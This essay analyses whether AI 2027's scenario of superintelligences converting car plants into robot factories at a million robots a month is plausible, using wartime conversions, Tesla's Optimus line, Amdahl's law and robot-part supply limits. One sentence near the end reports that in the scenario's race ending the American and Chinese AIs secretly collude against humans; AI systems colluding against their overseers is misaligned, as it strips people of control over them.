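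In its October announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), Tesla called these its first production-quality robots and said they proved that its manufacturing process suits a commercial product. Musk was more cautious on the earnings call, where he said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line and would probably need "a year, maybe longer" to reach a million robots a year (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

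Tesla hasn't said how many robots it has made, according to Infobae's *Tesla comienza a fabricar robots Optimus* (2026). Its third-quarter update lists the line as in "Early Ramp" and sets no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). In July Tesla said it would use the first robots itself, to collect training data and develop their abilities. Fremont therefore shows how long it took to build the first unit, but the time to reach full-rate production is still only a forecast. Musk's forecasts are often optimistic, and cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) also quotes him as saying that parts of the design are still changing.

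If the forecast is right, the conversion will have taken at least twenty-one months from announcement to full rate, close to the twenty-three months that wartime companies took to convert car-engine factories. Better factories and shared components don't seem to have made conversion much faster, at least when the product is new. The wartime average may therefore be a fair baseline for robots, as Alexander assumed, although it is shorter than the three years he used.

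Kokotajlo argued that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Halving Musk's forecast gives ten and a half months or more, which fits the one year the scenario allows for a single production line. The calculation depends on a ramp-up that has barely begun and on Tesla meeting a date Musk has already hedged.

Some of Tesla's circumstances favored a fast conversion and others didn't. InsideEVs reports that it already had a pilot line at Fremont, and it was working on Optimus prototypes well before 2026, so it had done much of the preparation before January. It also gave up very little production, because the old line could make 100,000 cars a year and Tesla was selling about 30,000. But Tesla faced no emergency and had little reason to hurry while the robots still couldn't do useful work. A company with a finished robot and a government desperate for more of them might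 have gone faster.

The old line at Fremont could make 100,000 cars a year, and Tesla wants to make a million robots a year in its place, or ten robots per car. AI 2027 assumes one robot per car. Todd's calculation by weight gives about nine after his 50% loss, which is much closer to Tesla's target. At ten robots per car, converting 10% of American car plants would yield a million robots a month. The slowdown ending requires that output, but its own calculation doesn't reach it.

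If Tesla manages it, that would strongly support the scenario, but there are reasons for doubt. The Model S and Model X were large luxury cars, so replacing a line for smaller, cheaper cars would probably give a lower ratio. And at Epoch AI's density, a million robots a year would take about eleven million square feet, nearly four times the floor space of Ford's whole Louisville plant. Tesla plans to fit them into part of one factory, so either its line is far denser than anything Epoch AI considered or the target is much too high.

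AI 2027 would need twelve lines like Fremont's running at full rate to make its million robots a month. Tesla plans to expand by putting up a building in Texas rather than converting more car lines. It is designing the second-generation line there for a long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year. If that plant ever reaches its capacity, it will make most of the robots in AI 2027's target.

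## Could superintelligent management make conversion three to five times faster?

Alexander and Kokotajlo give fairly specific reasons for their respective factors of three and five, though the numbers themselves may be guesses. Superintelligence could probably remove most of the time people lose to planning and correcting their mistakes. Whether that makes the whole conversion three times faster depends on how much of the remaining time is spent waiting for things like tools and test results.

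### What the AIs would do differently

Alexander told Patel that superintelligences wouldn't have the wartime planners' bureaucratic problems and would be good at logistics and at getting decisions out of other people's bureaucracies. Willow Run lost months to problems of this kind. But an ordinary wartime aircraft plant still took thirty-one months to reach full operation, so the speedup AI 2027 assumes needs other reasons too.

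Alexander's main example is Elon Musk. Around the year 2000, he said, nobody would have expected a company with limited resources to move two to five times faster than NASA, and then SpaceX did. He puts this down to Musk pressing every worker about every part, and thinks the main limit was the number of hours in Musk's day. A rocket's supply chain has 10,000 parts, far more than one person can follow, but a separate copy of a superintelligence could work on each of them full-time. (Patel joked that on this theory the superintelligence needn't be very smart, since it just yells at everyone.)

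This sort of attention could matter a lot, because a production line can't start until the last essential piece of equipment arrives. Suppose a conversion needs 10,000 items, and each has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them arrive on time is about one in 22,000. If constant attention raises the figure for each item to 99.999%, that chance rises to about 90%. In AI 2027, there are 400,000 copies of Agent-5. Assigning one to each of the roughly 30,000 dies that Ford needed for the B-24 would take less than a tenth of them.

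Patel answered that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments, many of which failed in ways nobody expected. He and Alexander could both be right, since a program can be several times faster than NASA's and still take twenty years. SpaceX also had to wait for castings and test flights, so Alexander's "two times, five times" speed-up covers the whole job, including the waiting. The comparison's weakness is that NASA in 2000 was under much less pressure than the aircraft industry in 1943, and was probably easier to beat.

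A reader of Todd's article doubted that suppliers would cooperate, recalling that Musk had trouble even persuading manufacturers to make Tesla's doors in an unusual shape. An AI company as rich as OpenBrain could pay more than Tesla did, but it would still have to wait if the supplier didn't own the right machine.

AI 2027 also expects AIs to direct factory workers step by step, which is one of the less controversial parts of its case. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects robots to spread much more slowly than the scenario does. Yet he told Asterisk that AIs could in theory run things through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Coaching should shorten training and prevent mistakes, but there is a limit to how fast a person can bolt down a machine. Forethought guessed that coaching might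 double workers' productivity. Longer hours would add to this. Willow Run operated 108 hours a week in its record month, and a plant that never stops operates 168, which is 56% more. But the extra hours require more workers, and wartime managers could have made the same gain if they had found enough people.

Kokotajlo puts the most weight on learning. He gave Patel three reasons why superintelligences might gain the practical experience they need in about a year. There would be about a million of them, which he thought comparable to the existing scientific workforce; they would think 50 or 100 times faster than people; and, most important, they would learn more from each experiment than the best human could. Alexander added that they would rely more on simulation. He suggested that if engineers now do half their work by simulation and half by testing, AIs might quickly get to 90% simulation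 and 10% testing. That would cut testing to a fifth of its current amount if the total amount of work stayed the same.

Fast thinking helps less in a factory than in software research, because engineers testing a bearing still have to wait for it to wear out. Learning more from each test does help, since they then need fewer tests.

Of the reasons given for faster conversion, waived regulation is the easiest to count twice. In *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) suggested to Kokotajlo that a superintelligence might know how to build the perfect robot plumber and still need land and supply chains that people control. Douthat guessed that getting from the finished design to large numbers of factories would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo thought it would be substantially faster. He imagined the AIs telling the president that they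 could transform the economy in one year if he waived regulations, or in ten years under the existing ones.

In Kokotajlo's example, the AIs are equally capable with or without government help, so that help accounts for the entire tenfold difference. But the wartime record already includes that kind of help. A special economic zone therefore supports using the wartime speed as a baseline, but gives little reason to multiply it by three or five.

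### How waiting limits the gain

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. He was writing about computers with many processors, but the same applies to other kinds of work. If a trip consists of an hour's drive and an hour's wait for a ferry, a car that goes ten times faster cuts the trip from two hours to 66 minutes, and no car can cut it to less than an hour.

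The same reasoning applies to Alexander's thirty-six months. Let *p* be the share of that time that is physical waiting, which planning can't shorten, and suppose that everything else goes *k* times faster. The waiting still takes 36*p* months, and the rest now takes 36(1 − *p*)/*k*. Dividing the original thirty-six months by the new total gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*)

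If *k* is unlimited, the rest takes no time and the speed-up is 1/*p*. A threefold speed-up then requires *p* to be at most a third, or twelve months of waiting, and a fivefold one requires at most a fifth, or about seven months. In practice *k* is finite. If it is ten, the limits fall to about 26% (just over nine months) for a threefold speed-up and 11% (four months) for a fivefold one.

The table gives the overall speed-up for different amounts of waiting. Its second column uses a *k* of four, because Kokotajlo argued that a superintelligence would be at least four times faster than ordinary industrialists.

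| Waiting within the 36 months | Rest goes 4 times faster | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 months | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 18 months | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In a comment on Todd's article, Kokotajlo once made a stronger claim that is hard to reconcile with these figures. He wrote that if superintelligence is involved at every level, the *lower* bound should be something like five times an estimate based on human speed in cases like the war. For the upper bound, he suggested the "bathtub" nanotechnology of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI goes almost straight to the right designs and hardly needs experiments.

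Five is a lower bound on the speedup only if we can be nearly certain that unavoidable waiting made up less than a fifth of the wartime conversion time, since even an infinitely fast planner couldn't shorten that waiting. This could be true, but the reasons given are mostly about planning and learning, and they don't include an estimate of the waiting. Five looks more like an optimist's central estimate than a lower bound.

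The scenario is more plausible with a shorter baseline, such as the twenty-three months the car-engine factories took. If everything but the waiting went ten times faster, the plant could still reach full rate within a year even if nearly eleven of those months were waiting.

### How much of a conversion is waiting?

Any value of *p* is a guess, because the wartime averages don't separate waiting from work. Better planning clearly can't shorten some steps. Steel dies have to be cast, machined and hardened, concrete under a heavy press has to cure, and a wear test has to run for its full length. Better planning also can't shorten the wait for a toolmaker who is already working at full capacity. It could shorten the time spent drawing the tools, negotiating contracts and redoing botched work.

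Much of the job is somewhere in between. People have to carry, bolt and wire the equipment, and superintelligence might speed this up by a factor of two or three, but hardly by ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the thirty-six months consist of twelve months of planning and correcting mistakes, eighteen of manual work and six of waiting. If planning becomes ten times faster, and coaching and round-the-clock shifts make manual work three times faster, the total falls to a little over thirteen months, a speed-up of 2.7. Even instant planning would only reduce it to twelve months, which matches Alexander's factor of three. A factor of five would require still faster manual work or less waiting.

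Tesla's robot line at Fremont gives a rough idea of how much of a real conversion is physical changeover. The changeover took about five and a half months, and Musk's forecast implies at least twenty-one months from announcement to full rate. If the changeover could not be shortened and everything else went ten times faster, the total would be about seven months, again a threefold speed-up. This estimate favors the scenario because it assumes better management can shorten the whole ramp-up. On the other hand, General Motors' twelve-week refit of Willow Run suggests that the physical minimum for a changeover may be well below five and a half months.

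Amdahl's formula also assumes that steps happen one after another, but in a real conversion they overlap. Suppose engineers spend nine months designing a line while a toolmaker spends six months building presses ordered at the start. The presses don't delay anything, so nobody would record those six months as waiting. If a superintelligence finishes the design in under a month, the company still has to wait for the presses, so the two steps together take six months instead of nine. When faster planning creates a wait like this, the real speed-up is smaller than the formula suggests.

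A planner can also try to shorten the waits themselves, and this is probably the best argument for a factor as high as five. Patel suggested that some advances might depend on a single slow technology. Alexander replied that there is often more than one way to do something, and that superintelligences would look for the way with the fewest bottlenecks. In a factory, this might mean designing a joint around a motor that is already on sale, or replacing a stamped part with one that a shop can machine or print without a die. The part would cost more but production could start sooner, which is the opposite of the choice Ford made with its hard steel dies.

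Parallel work would help too. A company could order tools for three versions of a part before tests show which is best, then scrap the two sets it doesn't need. It could also pay for spare capacity, such as toolmakers on standby and warehouses of standard components. A company worth $10 trillion could afford this waste.

Spare capacity has to exist before the rush, though. In the race ending, Agent-5 has about half a year to arrange it, between its first use and the founding of the zones. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts buying plants the same month it has Safer-3, which leaves almost no time to build up spare capacity.

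### Learning more from each robot

Conversion includes the ramp-up from the first robot to full production. Willow Run took eighteen months to go from its first bomber to full rate, half of Alexander's three-year figure, so the case for converting factories three to five times faster depends heavily on a faster ramp-up.

Economists describe learning in production with Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost per unit falls by roughly the same percentage. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion assumes that halving the cost takes 1 to 2.5 doublings for most hardware and 0.2 doublings for computer chips.

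A reader whose expectations were similar to AI 2027's objected that superintelligences should need fewer doublings than people because they learn faster. One of the note's authors replied that if a superintelligence learns ten times more from every robot it makes, a robot industry might reach a given growth rate with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. But on this view the gain comes only once, when superintelligences take over, and each later doubling cuts costs by the same percentage as before.

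Learning ten times as much per unit is equivalent to about 3.3 doublings of total production. By Forethought's figures for hardware, that would cut the cost per robot by 60% to 90% from the outset. The time saved depends on what limits output. If equipment and hiring determine how quickly output can rise, and it rises steadily, total production grows with the square of time. Learning the same lessons from a tenth as many robots would then take about a third of the time. If inexperience is the only limit, the ramp-up could take a tenth as long, because early lessons raise output and higher output brings more lessons.

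The first assumption would cut Willow Run's eighteen months to just under six, and the second to less than two. Six months seems more realistic, though perhaps still too short, because Ford also didn't have enough workers or housing.

The discussion under Forethought's note also considered whether the factor of ten might be too low. The reader asked whether mediocre ten-year-olds running a robot company would simply need ten times as many robots to learn what Tesla's engineers learn. The Forethought author thought they would get stuck and might never make a working robot. If so, human engineers may also be heading for a limit that superintelligences could pass.

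The reader also pointed out that modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while an ancient culture might have failed a thousand times first. The author liked the example and acknowledged that superintelligences might improve the process of developing technology by just as much. The ratio could then be around 10,000 to one.

How far this applies to a converted car plant depends on whether making robots is like building a rope bridge, which engineers get right because the physics is simple and they can measure the rope. Fitting and wiring a robot may be like that, but predicting wear probably isn't, at least until someone has run a lot of robots for a long time.

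### Critics who expect years or decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods from innovation (turning those methods into products), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use, which may require firms, laws and social norms to change). Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the later stages. Their example is the self-driving car, which took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads.

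In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarized this speed limit by saying that developers have to wait for real-world data and that people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. A robot plant would have to wait for data in any political climate. People's reluctance would be a milder problem, since early robots could work in fenced-off parts of a factory.

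The history of electric power is an even closer parallel, because it involved converting factories. Electric motors existed in the late 1800s but took about fifty years to transform factory production, according to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*. Replacing a steam engine with one big motor brought little benefit. Owners had to give each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the floor to suit the flow of work. They had no deadline, and presumably somebody had to discover the better layouts by trial and error. A superintelligence could work out the layout beforehand, and an arms race would supply the deadline. The fifty years show how slow conversion can be without a known layout or a deadline, but they don't show how long the physical work takes.

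The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The group adds that its scenario relies mainly on AI companies, governments and the military. It also argues that self-driving cars have taken two decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, whereas teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that future AI need not be so inefficient.

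These are good replies about software, but they don't carry over well to car plants. A doctor can use ChatGPT without asking the hospital, but converting a factory requires its owner's agreement and a large crew. The point about bold users holds for the first plant, since one willing carmaker would be enough, but making a million robots a month would need many more. The AI Futures Project acknowledges "more barriers" to industrial uses of AI, especially those that involve building robots and retrofitting factories. It doesn't think these barriers will be insurmountable, but they could still take three years to overcome.

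Lee, the skeptic in Asterisk, allowed 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to mass deployment. He bases this partly on Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He couldn't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of thin profits, repairs and the engineering needed to make the robots reliable. A government desperate for robots could ignore the thin profits, but it would still have to deal with the breakdowns.

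Lee's endpoint, at least 100 million robots, would also take much longer to reach than AI 2027's target. At a million robots a month, making 100 million takes more than eight years even if none wear out. Lee's lower figure of ten years is therefore compatible with output reaching a million a month by about the second year.

He raises a separate problem about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, restarting the chip plants might take decades. Cotra answered that companies will train AIs on this kind of knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AIs may become good enough at experimenting to figure it out themselves. In AI 2027 the workers are still there, so the AIs can also watch them and ask them questions. That should work well for car production but help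 less with humanoids, since no workforce has yet learned to mass-produce them.

Kokotajlo accepts a version of the problem. When Patel imagined a Roman emperor who decides to mechanize the empire but has no idea of the next step, Kokotajlo called it a decent analogy. He compared superintelligences to modern people sent back to Rome, who would know roughly what to aim for but lack the hands-on skill to build it. He said he didn't know whether such people could bring about an industrial revolution in 200 years instead of 2,000, or even in 20.

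The objection most grounded in factory experience came from a commenter on *AI 2040* who had spent a lot of time in industrial environments. One of the scenario's authors had written that power and chips do slow the build-up, but not enough to prevent the growth in the scenario, and that AI companies close to automating their own research are probably also close to having robots that can build and run mines and power plants. The commenter didn't think being close to automated research implied being close to such robots. General intelligence often isn't enough in a plant, they argued, because many basic tasks need specialists, and even folding sheet metal is brutally hard for machine learning. They expected factories that build themselves to take years to get running "in the extremely aggressive case", with permits, raw materials and logistics as the main obstacles.

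An AI that can do all AI research could probably learn to fold sheet metal, so the author's reply answers that half of the objection fairly well, but it doesn't address the deliveries. The commenter's historical evidence is weaker. The commenter noted that SpaceX started before Facebook and LinkedIn and is only now going public, long after they became household names. However, when a company goes public depends partly on what its owners want, and SpaceX was developing new rockets, which is a different job from refitting a plant. Alexander also uses SpaceX as his example of speed.

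### Do the critics disagree about AI or about factories?

Some of these critics doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the way AI 2027 describes, and their long estimates mostly reflect that doubt. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces AI 2027's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor to this disagreement. In AI 2027, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas in *AI as Normal Technology* progress depends on constant feedback between research and real-world use. Someone who holds the second view doesn't expect large numbers of superintelligences to appear while factories are still as they are today, and so has no particular reason to ask how quickly superintelligences could convert those factories.

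The two disagreements partly overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument for slow effects holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so part of it applies to factories directed by superintelligence. They also doubt that AI can do much better than trained people at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think chance leaves little room for improvement. A planner with those limits would be less help with reluctant suppliers or governments. The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to think they lie at the human level.

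The table separates the estimates by what they time and whether they take superintelligence for granted.

| Who | Estimate | What it times | Superintelligence assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | AI's transformation of the economy | No |
| Lee | 10 to 20 years | Working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more robots | Not stated |
| Commenter on *AI 2040* | Years at the fastest | Getting self-building factories running | Not stated |
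| Douthat | 5 to 10 years | Finished robot design to large numbers of factories | Yes |
| Patel | About 10 years | Superintelligence to an economy that could run without people | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | About 1 year | The same as Patel | Yes |

Patel and Douthat are the most useful critics here because they accept superintelligence for the sake of argument and still expect a long wait. Neither claimed much precision. Patel said he would need to think about the numbers, and Douthat was drawing on experience of things like zoning disputes.

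A low speed-up factor alone can't explain Douthat's and Patel's answers of five or ten years. Even if superintelligence made no difference, a plant would reach full rate in three years on Alexander's baseline. A longer estimate has to assume conditions worse than those of the war, or a much bigger job than converting a plant. Douthat seems to have had worse conditions in mind, since he talked about land and about who controls the supply chains. Patel was timing the bigger job, including mines and chip plants.

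## Could converted factories get the parts for a million robots a month?

A converted car plant only assembles robots, so their motors, sensors and gearboxes must be made elsewhere. If all twelve million robots a year were humanoids of today's design, the parts almost certainly could not be ready within a year. The world now makes enough of the scarcest gearboxes for about half a million humanoids a year. The target is much easier to believe if only a small share of the robots are humanoids, which AI 2027's definition of a robot allows.

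The April 2026 report from Epoch AI compares the parts a humanoid robot needs with world production of each. It thanks Kokotajlo for feedback and Romeo Dean, another of AI 2027's authors, for ideas behind much of the work on components. So at least two of the scenario's authors have thought about this problem, although AI 2027 says little about it.

### Space and parts are separate limits

Epoch AI estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. It doesn't expect that pace to be a reliable guide to future output, because so few robots have been made. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 for 2026, somewhat more than the 64,000 the trend would give. A million a month, or 12 million a year, would be about 750 times the 2025 output.

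The floor space to build a million humanoids a month already exists. At Epoch AI's figure for output per square foot, production would need 133 million square feet, which is probably about the total in American car plants, or two dozen factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Using all of the American space would end the country's car production, but a planner could spread the work over several countries.

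Converting another assembly plant adds floor space but doesn't increase the supply of gearboxes, and plants can't build more robots than they have parts for. Plants able to assemble twelve million humanoids a year would use up the world's current annual output of the scarcest gearboxes in about fifteen days.

### Why the gearboxes are scarce

An electric motor spins fast with little torque (twisting force), but a robot's knee has to turn slowly while carrying a lot of weight. A reducer sits between them and trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with almost 100 times the torque after friction.

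Humanoids use three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, several small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. Robot makers use these in joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. A cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, has a lobed disc that rolls around a ring of pins. A strain wave reducer has a thin, flexible toothed cup that an oval plug bends against a rigid ring. It is very compact, so it suits wrists and fingers.

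The parts all need to fit together with almost no slack. A tenth of a degree of play in a shoulder moves a hand 70 centimeters away by more than a millimeter, which is enough to miss a small screw hole. Strain wave reducers are especially hard to produce in quantity, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, and only a few companies make them. Making them requires dedicated tooling and precise measuring equipment, and a new production line has to go through a long qualification process before customers will rely on it.

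Still, reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Epoch AI points out that Chinese companies are already expanding quickly and accepting lower profits than established Japanese companies.

### How many more parts would the target need?

A humanoid in Epoch AI's parts list has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. Building a million a month would take 72 million planetary and 48 million cycloidal reducers a year. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so output of each would have to rise 24-fold.

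The next table extends the calculation to other parts. The middle column is Epoch AI's ceiling, the number of humanoids the world could make if its entire output of that part went into them. The last column divides twelve million by the ceiling.

| Part | Humanoids a year from all current output | Increase needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
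| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | about 10-fold |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million | about 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | about 3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | almost 3-fold |

Other parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors of the kind found in phones, and tens of billions of bearings. It also makes 2 billion kWh of batteries, and twelve million robots with 2.4 kWh each would use less than 1.5% of that capacity.

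The ceilings are too high in one respect, because other industries already use these parts. Cycloidal reducers fill over 75% of the joints in industrial robots, according to *On the potential of high ratio planetary gearboxes for next generation robots*. If a typical robotic arm has six joints, it uses about 4.5 cycloidal reducers, so the 570,000 arms made in 2025 would have needed about 2.6 million, which is more than Epoch AI thinks the world makes. Perhaps the share has fallen since the paper was published, or Epoch AI's figure is low. Either way, arms seem to use most of the supply. If humanoids got all the cycloidal reducers, hardly any new arms could be made, and the converted factories would need new arms.

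In another respect the ceilings may be too low. Few companies publish how many of these parts they make, so Epoch AI thinks its production figures for parts such as servo motors, torque sensors and roller screws are probably underestimates. Demand is just as uncertain. CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, a submission from a Georgetown University research center, calls demand for robots and their components "nearly impossible" to estimate without a standard parts list. The 24-fold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, though even a 12-fold increase in a year would be enormous.

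McKinsey considers cycloidal gearboxes easier to scale up than strain wave ones because they have broader industrial uses and looser tolerances, but cycloidal gearboxes are scarcer by Epoch AI's figures. Both can be right, since Epoch AI's ceiling depends on what factories make now, while McKinsey is judging how easily they could make more. McKinsey's view is mildly good news for the scenario, because one of the two tightest limits may also be one of the easier ones to loosen.

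### Better hands need more gears

Epoch AI's parts list is for a fairly cheap robot without very dexterous hands. Epoch AI says the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if much of the industry moved to hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus. Finger reducers are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing strain wave reducer factories might need new equipment to make them.

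McKinsey counts half as many actuators in the Optimus hands as Epoch AI does. It gives 50 for the third-generation pair, plus 28 in the body.

At McKinsey's lower count of 78 actuators per robot, building twelve million robots a year would take over 900 million actuators. If every hand actuator used a strain wave reducer, the world's current output of these reducers would be enough for fewer than 200,000 robots, and they would become the tightest limit on production. That is an extreme case, because a finger can use a simpler gear or a cable, but it shows why the "minimum viable" robot that Kokotajlo described, with fat fingers and a short life, matters so much to the timetable.

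Robots that run day and night will wear out some joints before the rest of the machine, so reducer makers would have to supply spares as well as parts for new robots. If the average robot needed one full replacement set of reducers during its life, demand for reducers would eventually double, though not in the first year.

### Parts from the other side of an arms race

In AI 2027, the US and China are preparing to fight each other, and China controls the supply of many robot parts. Every compact, powerful joint motor depends on magnets made with rare-earth metals. McKinsey estimates that China does about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. It also says that recent changes to Chinese export licensing have already disrupted supplies, and that Musk has said magnet shortages affected Optimus production. China also makes a large share of many other robot components,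 and its parts makers, robot companies and customers are often in the same industrial districts. Epoch AI thinks this proximity lets them improve their products much faster than more scattered competitors.

A shortage of magnets could be worse for converted plants in Detroit than the shortage of reducers. An American company with enough money can order more gear-cutting machines, but it can't order magnets from a country that has stopped selling them. The accelerated growth in AI 2027 depends partly on trade between the special economic zones and the ordinary human economy, where China supplies a large share of robot parts. China's own zones would have a big advantage, so a million robots a month is more believable as a combined total for both countries than for the United States alone.

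The United States could get around an embargo by stockpiling magnets in advance or by using motors without rare earths. Patsnap, which sells patent data, finds that the appliance makers Gree, LG and Midea hold most of the patents on such motors, so the technology exists, though it may make a robot's joints heavier or weaker. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans, so they might also find a reason to keep shipping magnets.

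### How far could people get in three years?

Epoch AI imagines that demand for capable robots suddenly becomes enormous at the end of 2027, and asks how many the world could be making per year by the end of 2030. For humanoids, it considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of new factories open on schedule. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably have to be simple ones without dexterous hands.

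The reducers largely explain the range. On current expansion plans, Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which is roughly enough for its lower range. If demand jumped suddenly, it thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. AI 2027's target would need a 24-fold increase, which is near the top of that 10- to 30-fold range.

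The start dates happen to match closely. Epoch AI's jump in demand comes at the end of 2027, just after AI 2027's Agent-5 arrives. In the race ending, production reaches a rate of twelve million a year by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's plausible range still stops at ten million two years later. (Musk has been less ambitious for his own company. The Week's *The robot revolution* quotes him as promising a million robots a year by 2030.)

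Epoch AI's range is for an expansion run by people, without robots that help build more robots, so it can't show that AI 2027 is wrong. It does give a baseline independent of the bomber plant. If people could reach twelve million humanoids a year in a little over three years, an AI would have to be three or four times faster to do it in one year, which is close to the factors Alexander and Kokotajlo chose. But the three-year figure already assumes good luck, and the AI would have to speed up gear cutting and qualification tests as well as management.

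Epoch AI's central estimate for quadrupeds, the four-legged robots that companies mostly use for inspection and security, is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. Adding 5 to 10 million humanoids would bring the total to 13 to 25 million walking robots a year.

Humanoids and quadrupeds both need planetary reducers, though. Epoch AI's ceilings imply that a quadruped uses four. Ten million humanoids and fifteen million quadrupeds would need 120 million in total, but a 30-fold increase in today's output would give only 90 million. The low ends of both forecasts would need 62 million, which is within that limit. So production can't reach the upper ends of both forecasts unless planetary reducer output grows more than 30-fold or the designs change.

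### Designing around the shortage

The best defence of AI 2027 on this point is probably that the number of reducers in a 2026 humanoid is a poor guide to a robot that a superintelligence designs in 2028. Human engineers have already switched gearboxes several times. Makers of the lightweight arms that work beside people moved towards strain wave drives, and some later went back to planetary ones. Patsnap reports that the humanoid company Figure AI has filed seven patents on cycloidal reducers, and interprets them as insurance against a shortage of strain wave drives.

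Substitutions tend to move the shortage somewhere else. A larger motor needs less gearing but more magnet material. A robot on wheels has no hips, knees or ankles, which saves many of the planetary reducers, but its elbows still need gears. Software can compensate for some slack in a cheap gearbox, but it can't stop the gearbox from wearing out. A superintelligence might find a design that avoids all the scarce parts at once, but there would be no factories yet to make the new parts.

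Frequent redesign also makes quick expansion harder. McKinsey thinks suppliers will build for high volume only once robot makers offer predictable orders for several years, stable designs and common standards for how parts connect. OpenBrain could easily provide the orders by paying in advance. The AIs would have to keep the design stable, as the car industry wanted the Air Corps to do in 1941.

### Converting the parts makers too

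Converting transmission plants as well would help supply the reducers. A conventional automatic transmission contains several sets of planetary gears, so the car industry already cuts far more planetary gears than the robot industry does. However, car transmissions tolerate more slack than robot reducers do, and their gears are the wrong size for robots.

According to McKinsey, the overlap with electric cars helps with motors and bearings but not with sensors that measure force and touch. Makers have to calibrate each six-axis force sensor carefully and have automated little of the work, so converting a car plant wouldn't add much to the supply of these sensors.

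Some car suppliers have already started making robot parts. McKinsey describes a large, unnamed one that went from no humanoid business to being a key actuator supplier in under two years. That is quick for ordinary business, but the robot makers it supplies still need very few actuators. In Europe, only the German car-parts maker Schaeffler builds these actuators in volume, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*.

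Epoch AI's figures imply twelve strain wave gearboxes per humanoid, so AI 2027's target of a million robots a month would require 144 million gearboxes a year. The Robot Report describes a supplier that hopes to use its experience with these gearboxes for humanoids. It has sold more than 2 million over ten years, or about 200,000 a year, so the target would require the average output of more than 700 such suppliers.

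Tesla has gone further and designs its own motors and gearboxes for Optimus. It plans to build a million robots a year at Fremont when the line reaches its full rate. If Optimus used the parts on Epoch AI's list, that would require twice the world's current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Its actual parts differ, but Tesla can't buy what it needs from existing suppliers in those quantities. If Fremont does approach a million robots a year by late 2027 or 2028, the supply of robot joints will have at least doubled in about two years. That would make the scenario's growth in parts production look less outlandish and give the AIs a bigger industry to expand.

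Parts factories and assembly plants can convert at the same time, so their delays don't simply add up. But both need machine tools, and gear makers need specialized grinding and measuring machines that carmakers would also be ordering. Robot production would reach its full rate only when the slowest essential supplier did.

### Does the million have to be humanoids?

If every machine in Epoch AI's survey counts as a robot, the world has already passed AI 2027's target of a million a month. It made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones, which together come to about four million a month. AI 2027 obviously means machines that can do more industrial work than a vacuum cleaner, but the comparison shows how hard the target is to interpret without knowing what mix of robots it includes.

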